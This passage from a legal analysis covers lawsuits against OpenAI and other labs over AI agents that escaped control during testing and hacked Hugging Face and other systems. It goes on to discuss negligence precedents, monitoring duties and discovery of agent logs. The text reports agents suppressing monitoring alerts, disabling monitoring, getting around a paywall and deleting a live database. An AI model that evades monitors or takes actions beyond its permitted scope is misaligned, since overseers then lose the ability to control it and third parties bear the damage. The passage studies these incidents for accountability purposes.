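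The first claim is under California's unfair competition law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means, but one common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so monitoring plays much the same role as in the Hand test. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people of robust monitoring and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on those assurances.

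Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The disclosure supports the claim that the monitoring was weak, but it gives less support to the claim of deception, at least for the period after OpenAI made the weakness public.

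The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal theory that governments have used against smoky factories and blocked roads. The state must prove that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Some courts have applied the theory much more broadly. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was hazardous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the sale of products.

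OpenAI's case looks more like the factory than the paint, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The state will find it harder to show a danger to the public, since most of the known damage fell on one company and the attack ended in July. Bonta therefore relies on later discoveries. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government health databases, and that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition, since a "loss of control" might be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's best defense may be to show that it now monitors its tests properly, which would leave no nuisance for a court to stop.

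California wants an injunction, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a misleading safety promise once for each of a million customers who read it, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications about its pelvic mesh.

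The injunction matters more for monitoring. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor all its tests and send serious alerts to someone with the authority to stop a test. Violating the order would be contempt of court. The order would bind only OpenAI, but lawyers for other companies would read it as what a court considers adequate monitoring.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the first point some support, noting that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. But a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable,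 and after *The T.J. Hooper*, the fact that the rest of the industry was equally lax is a weak defence. The reports are better evidence of good faith, though they came after the attack and also gave the plaintiffs many of their facts.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, seven weeks before the state did. Its suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

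LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. The act lets the computer's owner sue for damages. LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers, so it relies on the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over a breach of another statute if they lost money or property as a result.

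LASST's claimed loss is staff time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), employees diverted "dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had diverted staff to respond to an insurer's policy. The court required that the diverted time serve the group's existing mission and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST, a legal advocacy group, spent the time preparing its lawsuit.

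If LASST gets past that problem, its main obstacle becomes the word "knowingly". According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Some of the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but nobody has settled whether a company "knows" what its agents wrote in their reasoning. LASST also cites AB 316, California's ban on the autonomy defence, but it must still prove that someone at OpenAI knew.

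The monitoring records would therefore be the most important evidence, and they seem to support LASST's case only in part. The June 27 alert shows that staff knew agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that they knew about Hugging Face before July 20. Willful blindness generally means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects, and an on-call employee who wrongly decided that a test could continue was probably just careless. Negligence would be easier to prove on the published facts.

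LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It does not seek damages. The proposed order doesn't mention monitoring, but OpenAI could hardly obey it without watching what its agents connect to. A judge may still hesitate to grant the order, since courts are wary of injunctions that mostly tell a defendant to follow the law. OpenAI has called the incident serious and the suit "completely without merit".

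### *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*

On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The groups are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, and a partner at the law firm that worked with him on the earlier suit. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the suit's aim as halting further development.

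The groups treat monitoring differently than the state does. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems, while Bonta's case assumes that OpenAI could have tested its models safely with better safeguards. If the groups are right, better monitoring would not be enough, and the companies would have to stop. Their argument resembles the negligence argument that some activities are unreasonable however carefully they are done.

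The plaintiffs have plenty of quotations about the risks of AI, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Their evidence of past harm is patchier. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they open with four incidents: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database, a false report to Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia vote counts. The news reports they cite attribute the first two to OpenAI's agents and the other two to Anthropic's. None of the four is attributed to Google, so a judge may want more evidence before ordering it to stop building models.

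As private plaintiffs, the groups also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. A general halt is a much bigger request to make of a state trial judge than an order about how one company runs its tests. In a separate case, Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a narrower restriction that would block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

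News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no ruling in any of the three San Francisco cases. OpenAI can first try to end them with a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss.

### Why nobody has claimed damages for negligence

Private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction and the return of money or property the defendant took from them, but not damages. An advocacy group that wanted damages in negligence would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty and harmed it, and a few dozen hours of staff time would be a weak basis for that claim. The attorney general represents the public, so he can ask for penalties and an injunction without proving that the state itself suffered a loss.

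Hugging Face could show a loss of its own, but it has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives in July and asked for details of the attack and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out that nothing forced OpenAI to provide either. A lawsuit would have let Hugging Face demand OpenAI's records of the attack.

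Whitmer says there are "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, and some are easy to guess. OpenAI is a customer, and discovery would expose Hugging Face's own security records. OpenAI would also blame part of the loss on flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Most of that loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and courts are reluctant to award purely financial losses in negligence cases. The computer-access statute does expressly cover an owner's reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but a claim under it would again raise the problem of proving knowledge. The statute allows three years to sue, so Hugging Face hasn't necessarily given up the claim.

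### Records that governments can demand

State attorneys general can subpoena a company's logs before suing, so they don't have to wait for discovery to see them. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. California's attorney general, Bonta, had sent several before filing suit, and he complains that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The disputed answers still seem to have been useful, because the figure of 80 losses of control came from what OpenAI told the state, and any later plaintiff can now cite it in a complaint.

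Fifteen attorneys general, from Pennsylvania, Texas, Florida and twelve other states, have also written to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it can show that they are safe. The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI can refuse to stop testing. But the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company expects a lawsuit, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not expect one after receiving the letter.

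The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating too. Bot Mutiny noted at the start of October that the agency had confirmed a probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC too can demand documents before it sues, so companies that promised monitoring may have to show whether they did it. These documents are usually confidential at first, but plaintiffs in later lawsuits often ask for copies.

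### From OpenAI's tests to an ordinary business

Much of the case against OpenAI would not apply to a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds. OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack, without the safeguards it puts in its products, and it had spent years warning about AI cyberattacks. A retailer buys a finished product with the safeguards on, can't retrain the model, and probably can't see all of its reasoning. A public nuisance claim also seems poorly suited to an agent whose mistakes affect a few hundred customers.

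The risk also differs, since OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions. Under the Hand test, if harm is a hundred times less likely and just as costly, a monitor that would have prevented $360,000 of harm a year prevents only $3,600. That would excuse an operator from buying most monitoring. However, OpenAI measured this on its own cybersecurity test, which is weak evidence about accidents with customer data. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, was a commercial product doing routine work.

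A retailer could also argue that it shouldn't be expected to do better than OpenAI, which missed the attack for a week despite having a security team and some of the world's best models. This argument is reasonable for subtle failures that only an expert would spot. It is much weaker if the retailer ignored an alert, because an operator doesn't need OpenAI's expertise to read a warning and switch an agent off.

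The deception claim is the easiest to apply to other operators. An operator that tells customers "our agents are monitored around the clock" when nobody is watching could face an unfair competition claim in California, even if it hasn't hacked anyone. This gives operators a reason to promise less monitoring, but business customers may insist on the promise before they sign, and the operator then has to keep it.

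The publicity may also affect businesses that make no promises. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* includes a forecast that people will come to see cyber incidents by agents as foreseeable and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protections. That seems right for agents that hold credentials or can run code on a network. An operator that let such an agent act without restrictions in early 2026 could plausibly say it had never heard of one attacking a third party, but it would have trouble saying so now.

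## What earlier software cases say about monitoring

People who lose money because of faulty software have seldom recovered it by suing for negligence. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives three reasons for this "liability wall" around software: the harm is usually intangible, licences disclaim liability, and it is hard to say what standard of care a developer should meet. All three would also hinder a claim against a business whose agent loses money or data. But courts and regulators in several fields have treated a failure to monitor software as a legal fault, and those cases are probably the best guide to how they will treat agents.

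### Why faulty software seldom led to damages

The economic loss rule bars negligence claims for financial loss that involves no injury to a person or damage to property. One reason for the rule is that a single careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of strangers money. For example, an accident that closes a bridge can take customers away from the shops on both sides. Another reason is that when the parties have a contract, judges prefer to hold them to what they agreed. Lawfare points out that software failures typically cause economic harm, such as business shutdowns and data breach cleanup costs, rather than physical injuries.

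Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent cancels an order by mistake, and the supplier's trucking company loses a day's work. The trucking company has lost only money and has no contract with the manufacturer, so its negligence claim would probably fail however badly the manufacturer supervised the agent. If the agent had instead opened a valve and flooded the trucking company's depot, the rule against recovering purely financial losses would not apply. Courts disagree about whether deleting data counts as property damage. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion would want to argue that their data was property.

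The exceptions vary by state. Many states allow a claim if the defendant breached a duty that exists independently of any contract, or if it had a special relationship with the plaintiff. In December 2014, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota applied each disputed state's law separately to customers' negligence claims over a data breach at the retailer Target. It dismissed the claims under the laws of Alaska, California, Illinois and Iowa, among others, but let those under the laws of Georgia, Idaho and the District of Columbia continue.

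Licence disclaimers can defeat even a strong complaint. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company underbid a job by $1.95 million because of a bug in Timberline's bidding software. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to what the customer had paid for the software.

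An operator that tried to recover its losses from its agent's developer would probably face similar terms, and it can put similar terms in its own contracts with customers. A disclaimer doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as the trucking company, but theirs are the claims the economic loss rule is most likely to bar. Courts often refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for gross negligence, which is a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence.

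Software lacks an agreed professional standard like the ones for doctors and accountants. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey declined to create a new tort of "computer malpractice". A plaintiff can still claim ordinary negligence, but must persuade a jury what reasonable care required without an accepted body of practice to cite. Businesses that run agents have even less shared practice than programmers do.

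### Claims that survived a motion to dismiss

Judges don't weigh evidence on a motion to dismiss, so the early rulings against Target, the hospital group UPMC and the security company CrowdStrike establish only that certain failures can support a claim, not that any of these companies was at fault.

Hackers stole card data and other information from about 110 million Target customers over more than three weeks in late 2013. According to press reports in 2014, Target's malware-detection software had alerted its security staff during the attack, and staff had turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Banks that had issued the cards sued Target for negligence, and Target argued that it had no duty to protect the banks from criminals.

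In *In re Target* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the banks' negligence claim proceed. The judge held that the banks had plausibly alleged harm from Target's own conduct in "disabling certain security features and failing to heed the warning signs". The allegation that Target had deliberately disabled a feature that would have prevented the harm was enough by itself to plead direct negligence. But the judge also cited a Minnesota statute protecting card data as evidence that the legislature already supported such a duty. A plaintiff suing over an AI agent's mistake will usually have no such statute to cite.

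In other ways, operators are in a weaker position than Target. Its best argument was that a criminal had caused the harm, and most operators can't say that about their own agents. An operator that turns off approval requests because they slow the agent down has done something much like what the banks accused Target of doing. Target settled before a jury could decide whether it had been negligent. Security Affairs' *Target agreed to pay $18.5 Million over 2013 data breach* lists payments of $67 million to Visa card issuers, $19 million to MasterCard issuers, over $20 million to banks and credit unions and $10 million to customers.

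*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) did more to weaken the economic loss rule. Thieves had stolen personal and financial information on all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, in Pennsylvania, and used some of it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged, among other things, that UPMC had failed to monitor its network security adequately and to recognise the breach in time. The trial judge dismissed the case because he found that there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data, that juries and expert witnesses could not workably develop them, and that recognising a duty could produce "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits".

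In *Dittman v. UPMC*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed that decision. UPMC had required its employees to provide the information and had stored it on an internet-connected computer system, allegedly without adequate security. The court held that someone whose own actions create a risk generally has a duty to take reasonable care, and that this existing duty applied to a new situation. It also held that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim, because the duty existed independently of any contract. The court did not say how much monitoring would have been reasonable, but its reasoning on duty would suit a claim over an agent, because an operator that connects an agent to its customers' accounts has also created a risk through its own actions.

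*Dittman* binds only courts applying Pennsylvania law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a pro-business legal group, described it as the first decision of its kind by a state appellate court, and noted that the few other such courts to consider the question had rejected such a broad duty. The case also concerned employees who had no real choice about handing over their data. A stranger who loses money because of an agent's mistake has a weaker relationship with the operator, and might lose the suit even in Pennsylvania.

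Delta sued its security software supplier, CrowdStrike, over a faulty update released on July 19, 2024, that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta complains that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing or "staged deployments". In a staged deployment, a company sends an update to a small group of machines and watches them before sending it to the rest. This combines testing with monitoring and gives the company time to react.

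In May 2025, Georgia trial judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrowed fraud claim. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), she noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, and cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The gross negligence claim could let Delta recover far more than its contract with CrowdStrike would otherwise allow.

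The ruling has little weight as precedent. Ellerbe applied what she called the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, and CrowdStrike maintains that Delta refused its help and had flawed systems that made the outage worse. The case was still pending when Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported the dismissal of a separate shareholder suit. Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse than Delta. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a federal statute deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services.

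### What regulators have required

Regulators' orders and settlements usually describe monitoring in more detail than judges do. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with the attorneys general of 47 states and the District of Columbia. The *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2017), which binds only Target, required the company to "maintain an appropriate system to collect logs and monitor network activity", investigate security events, and put a qualified executive in charge of its security programme. Target also had to deploy software to notify staff of unauthorised changes to critical files. Many of these obligations expired after five years, but the logging and monitoring obligation is not listed among them.

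The FTC has used its power over unfair business practices in a similar way. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC alleged that the breaches led to more than $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham had not monitored its network for the malware from the first attack, so the second went undetected for about two months, until customers reported fraudulent charges. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that careless cybersecurity can be an unfair practice and that Wyndham had fair notice of this. This was also a ruling on a motion to dismiss, but because it came from an appeals court, it binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Wyndham then settled without paying a fine and agreed to 20 years of security obligations, including annual audits.

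*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limits how vague an FTC order can be. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with personal information on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to adopt a reasonable data security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific, and a judge could not fairly punish a company for violating such a vague standard. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice. The FTC has since written more specific orders. California's case against OpenAI is in state court, which does not have to follow *LabMD*, but an injunction that told OpenAI only to monitor its agents "adequately" would be open to the same objection. An order to have someone review every serious alert within an hour would be easier to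 enforce.

The most detailed official account of a monitoring failure concerns Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order router, the system that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on August 1, the function began sending orders to the market and did not stop once the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

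Knight had received a warning before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), one of Knight's systems had sent a group of staff 97 emails by then, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by making them part of its monitoring.

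The firm's other monitoring failed too. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but their screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, generated no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so technicians tried to fix it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing only that problem.

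Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first under a 2010 rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks. The SEC therefore did not directly address negligence, and most AI agent operators are not brokers. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, so the SEC did not have to address duties to strangers. But a plaintiff's expert could use the order to illustrate careful supervision of a fast automated system, especially if the agent trades or makes payments.

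### Jury verdicts against Toyota and Tesla

Jury verdicts decide the facts of one case and create no binding rule. The vehicle cases also involved deaths, so the economic loss rule was not an obstacle. These cases are useful mainly because they show how access to code or data can affect what a plaintiff is able to prove.

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry failed to stop and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed the driver. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied the car's source code for many months in a secure room. He testified that part of the software could stop working while the throttle stayed open. Toyota had included a "watchdog", a component meant to detect such failures, but Barr said its design could not detect this one.

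Barr could not prove that the fault had occurred in Bookout's car, because the fault would have left no record. Government investigators, with help from NASA engineers, had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause for sudden acceleration in Toyotas. In October 2013 the jury nevertheless awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and soon began settling hundreds of similar claims. The verdict set no legal precedent, but it evidently changed how Toyota expected other juries to decide.

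*Benavides v. Tesla* depended more on recorded data. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The second claim alleges a failure to monitor the driver rather than the software.

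Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having key data from the crash until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

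Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July arguing against a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Its argument resembles the industry-custom defense that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*, although Tesla's case concerns product liability rather than ordinary negligence. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

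### Security frameworks and state safe harbours

The trial judge in *Dittman* thought that data security had no accepted standard of care. Written security frameworks partly fill that gap. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on merchants by contract, requires merchants to log access to card data, review the most important logs daily and keep them for a year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more general cybersecurity framework that covers detecting and responding to attacks. Neither is a general law, but plaintiffs cite departures from such standards as evidence of carelessness. Target's settlement with the states legally required the company to follow the card standard on the systems that handled its customers' cards.

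Following a framework doesn't prove a company was careful. Target said assessors had certified its compliance with the card standard in September 2013, weeks before the attack. An assessor can confirm that a company has monitoring software and a procedure for alerts without knowing what staff will do when a real alert arrives.

Some states nevertheless reward companies for adopting a framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act (2018) gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages, and a 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. These statutes don't require monitoring, but a company that wants the protection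 has to adopt a framework, and the main ones include monitoring.

The protection would be of limited use to operators. An agent that emails customer records to the wrong person may have caused a data breach, but one that deletes a database or pays refunds twice probably has not. Texas goes further in its AI statute, which took effect in January 2026 and which only the state's attorney general can enforce. It offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. This directly rewards companies for detecting failures, but only those that violate the statute.

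A broader safe harbour could cover negligence claims over agents. Pell and Dempsey (2024), in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, discuss Dempsey's proposal to base liability on product flaws and grant a safe harbour based on the development process. Hyperdimensional suggests that AI companies could get similar protection by meeting best practices set by the industry or a standards body. Under either approach, companies would know more clearly what to do. But *Target* is a reason to be careful about what qualifies for the protection, since an operator could have an excellent written process for alerts and still ignore the important one.

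### Applying the cases to agents

Alerts that nobody acted on would probably be the strongest evidence against an operator. An alert undercuts the claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It also suggests that the missing precaution would have taken little effort, because the operator already had the warning and only needed someone to read it. This is why the banks relied on Target's warning signs and why the SEC counted Knight's emails against it. The operator's best reply is that the alert was one of thousands and looked like all the others. Knight could at least say that it had never designed its emails as alerts, but this did not persuade the SEC.

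Other parts of these cases depend on software behaving the same way every time. If Delta is right, testing CrowdStrike's update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. Agents can act differently between runs, even with the same instructions. Herbosch compares a traditional program to a vending machine, which responds the same way to every coin and button press, whereas an AI system's developers and operators have not entirely determined its behaviour in advance. If an agent does something harmful in one run in 1,000, a single test will almost certainly miss it. An operator would need about 3,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

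An operator can therefore argue that careful testing would not have found the problem. But if the agent performs 50,000 runs a year, it will do something harmful about 50 times, so monitoring would have many chances to catch the problem. Records of individual runs also matter more because runs vary. Barr could study Toyota's code years after the crash because the code had not changed. Running an agent again may not reproduce what it did, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

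Most operators also can't inspect the model. Knight and Toyota could read their own code, but a retailer with a refund agent can usually only use the model over the internet. Even the developer can't read a model's internal numbers the way Barr read Toyota's code. It would be unreasonable to blame the retailer for missing a flaw it had no way to look for.

The retailer can still check what the agent does. The SEC criticized Knight partly for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a check would have caught the error even if nobody understood the old code. A retailer could compare the refunds its agent pays with the refunds customers have requested, and stop the agent if the totals diverge. That is much easier than predicting what the agent will do, and a jury could easily understand why the retailer should have done it.

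## Discovery: how existing agent logs become evidence and must be kept

A customer who sues a retailer in federal court over its refund agent can demand any relevant log the retailer has of what the agent did. The retailer has to stop deleting such logs once it reasonably expects the lawsuit. Under these rules, courts can punish a business for losing a record but not for failing to create one, which limits how far discovery alone can push operators towards logging.

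State courts have their own discovery rules, and California's will apply to the three San Francisco suits against OpenAI. The federal rules are still the best place to start, because many states have copied large parts of them and because the longest dispute so far over AI logs, a copyright case against OpenAI, is in federal court in New York.

### What a plaintiff can demand

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless the material is privileged, such as confidential legal advice. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

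Proportionality matters for agents because they produce so much text. Suppose a customer lost $150,000 in one harmful run and asks for the transcripts of all 50,000 runs that year. If it costs $4 to check each transcript for other people's personal information, the request would cost the operator $200,000, more than the claim is worth. A judge would probably narrow the request to the harmful run and perhaps 500 others with the same kind of error, which would cost about $2,000 to check. If 200 customers had each lost $150,000, their claims would total $30 million, and a request for the full year's transcripts might well be proportional.

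Rule 34 lets a plaintiff request documents and electronically stored information, including "data compilations", that are "stored in any medium". Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, points out that the rule has no exception for AI-generated data. A plaintiff could therefore ask for an agent's transcripts, tool calls, approvals, settings and alert history. The plaintiff can also specify the form, such as a searchable export, which is much more useful than screenshots. The operator normally has 30 days to respond or object.

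Courts have consistently treated AI prompts and outputs like other electronic records, according to *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Kilpatrick.

### Logs that a vendor holds

A party has to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". An operator whose agent runs on other companies' software may possess few of the records, so its duty to produce them may depend mainly on whether it controls them. According to Subject to Inquiry, a party controls records that it has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain, although some courts require the legal right. If the operator's contract lets it export its logs, or tell the vendor to stop deleting them, a judge could well decide that it had to do so.

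PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, could presumably see Railway's audit entries in its own account, so it probably controlled them while they existed. It probably didn't control the records that Railway's engineers kept for their own use. Nobody could produce prompts that Anthropic had agreed not to store. The Federal Rules allow a subpoena to the vendor, but it may come too late, because a vendor that doesn't know about the dispute may have already deleted the records.

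A vendor may also say that the customer controls the logs. In the copyright case, OpenAI has said that it does not have possession, custody or control of its enterprise customers' ChatGPT logs, according to a motion by the *New York Times* and other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An operator with an enterprise account could find that its vendor expects it to keep the logs. However, *Subject to Inquiry* suggests that courts may see a company that merely licenses an AI tool as too distant from the data to control it. An operator can settle some of this in advance through a contract that gives it the right to export logs and pause deletion.

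### The duty to preserve and the litigation hold

The duty to preserve evidence comes from judge-made law and begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. Kilpatrick's list of triggers includes a complaint, a subpoena, a formal investigation order and the point when a company knows, or should know, that someone may have a claim against it. A demand letter can be enough to trigger the duty, but an angry email may not be, since businesses receive many that never lead to lawsuits.

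A bad enough incident can trigger the duty to preserve evidence before anyone complains. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal judge in New York found that UBS's duty to preserve evidence about an employee, Laura Zubulake, began about four months before she filed a discrimination charge. Colleagues had been marking emails about her as privileged even though no lawyer was copied on them, which suggested that they expected a lawsuit. If an engineer writes "legal will want to see this" in a chat about an agent's mistake, that message may likewise be evidence that the operator expected one.

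Once the duty begins, Scheindlin wrote, a party must suspend its routine deletion and put in place a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep everything relevant. In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a Delaware court said that an organisation must also make sure people understand the hold and follow it. In *DR Distributors v. 21 Century Smoking* (2021), a federal court in Illinois said that lawyers can't just tell a client to "save everything". They also have to explain where the data might be and warn the client to turn off automatic deletion.

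A litigation hold for an agent should name each place its logs are stored and the date each store will start deleting them. It should also cover the agent's instructions, tool permissions and model version on the day of the incident. Otherwise the operator might keep a complete transcript and still be unable to show what it had allowed the agent to do.

### Rule 37(e) as a series of questions

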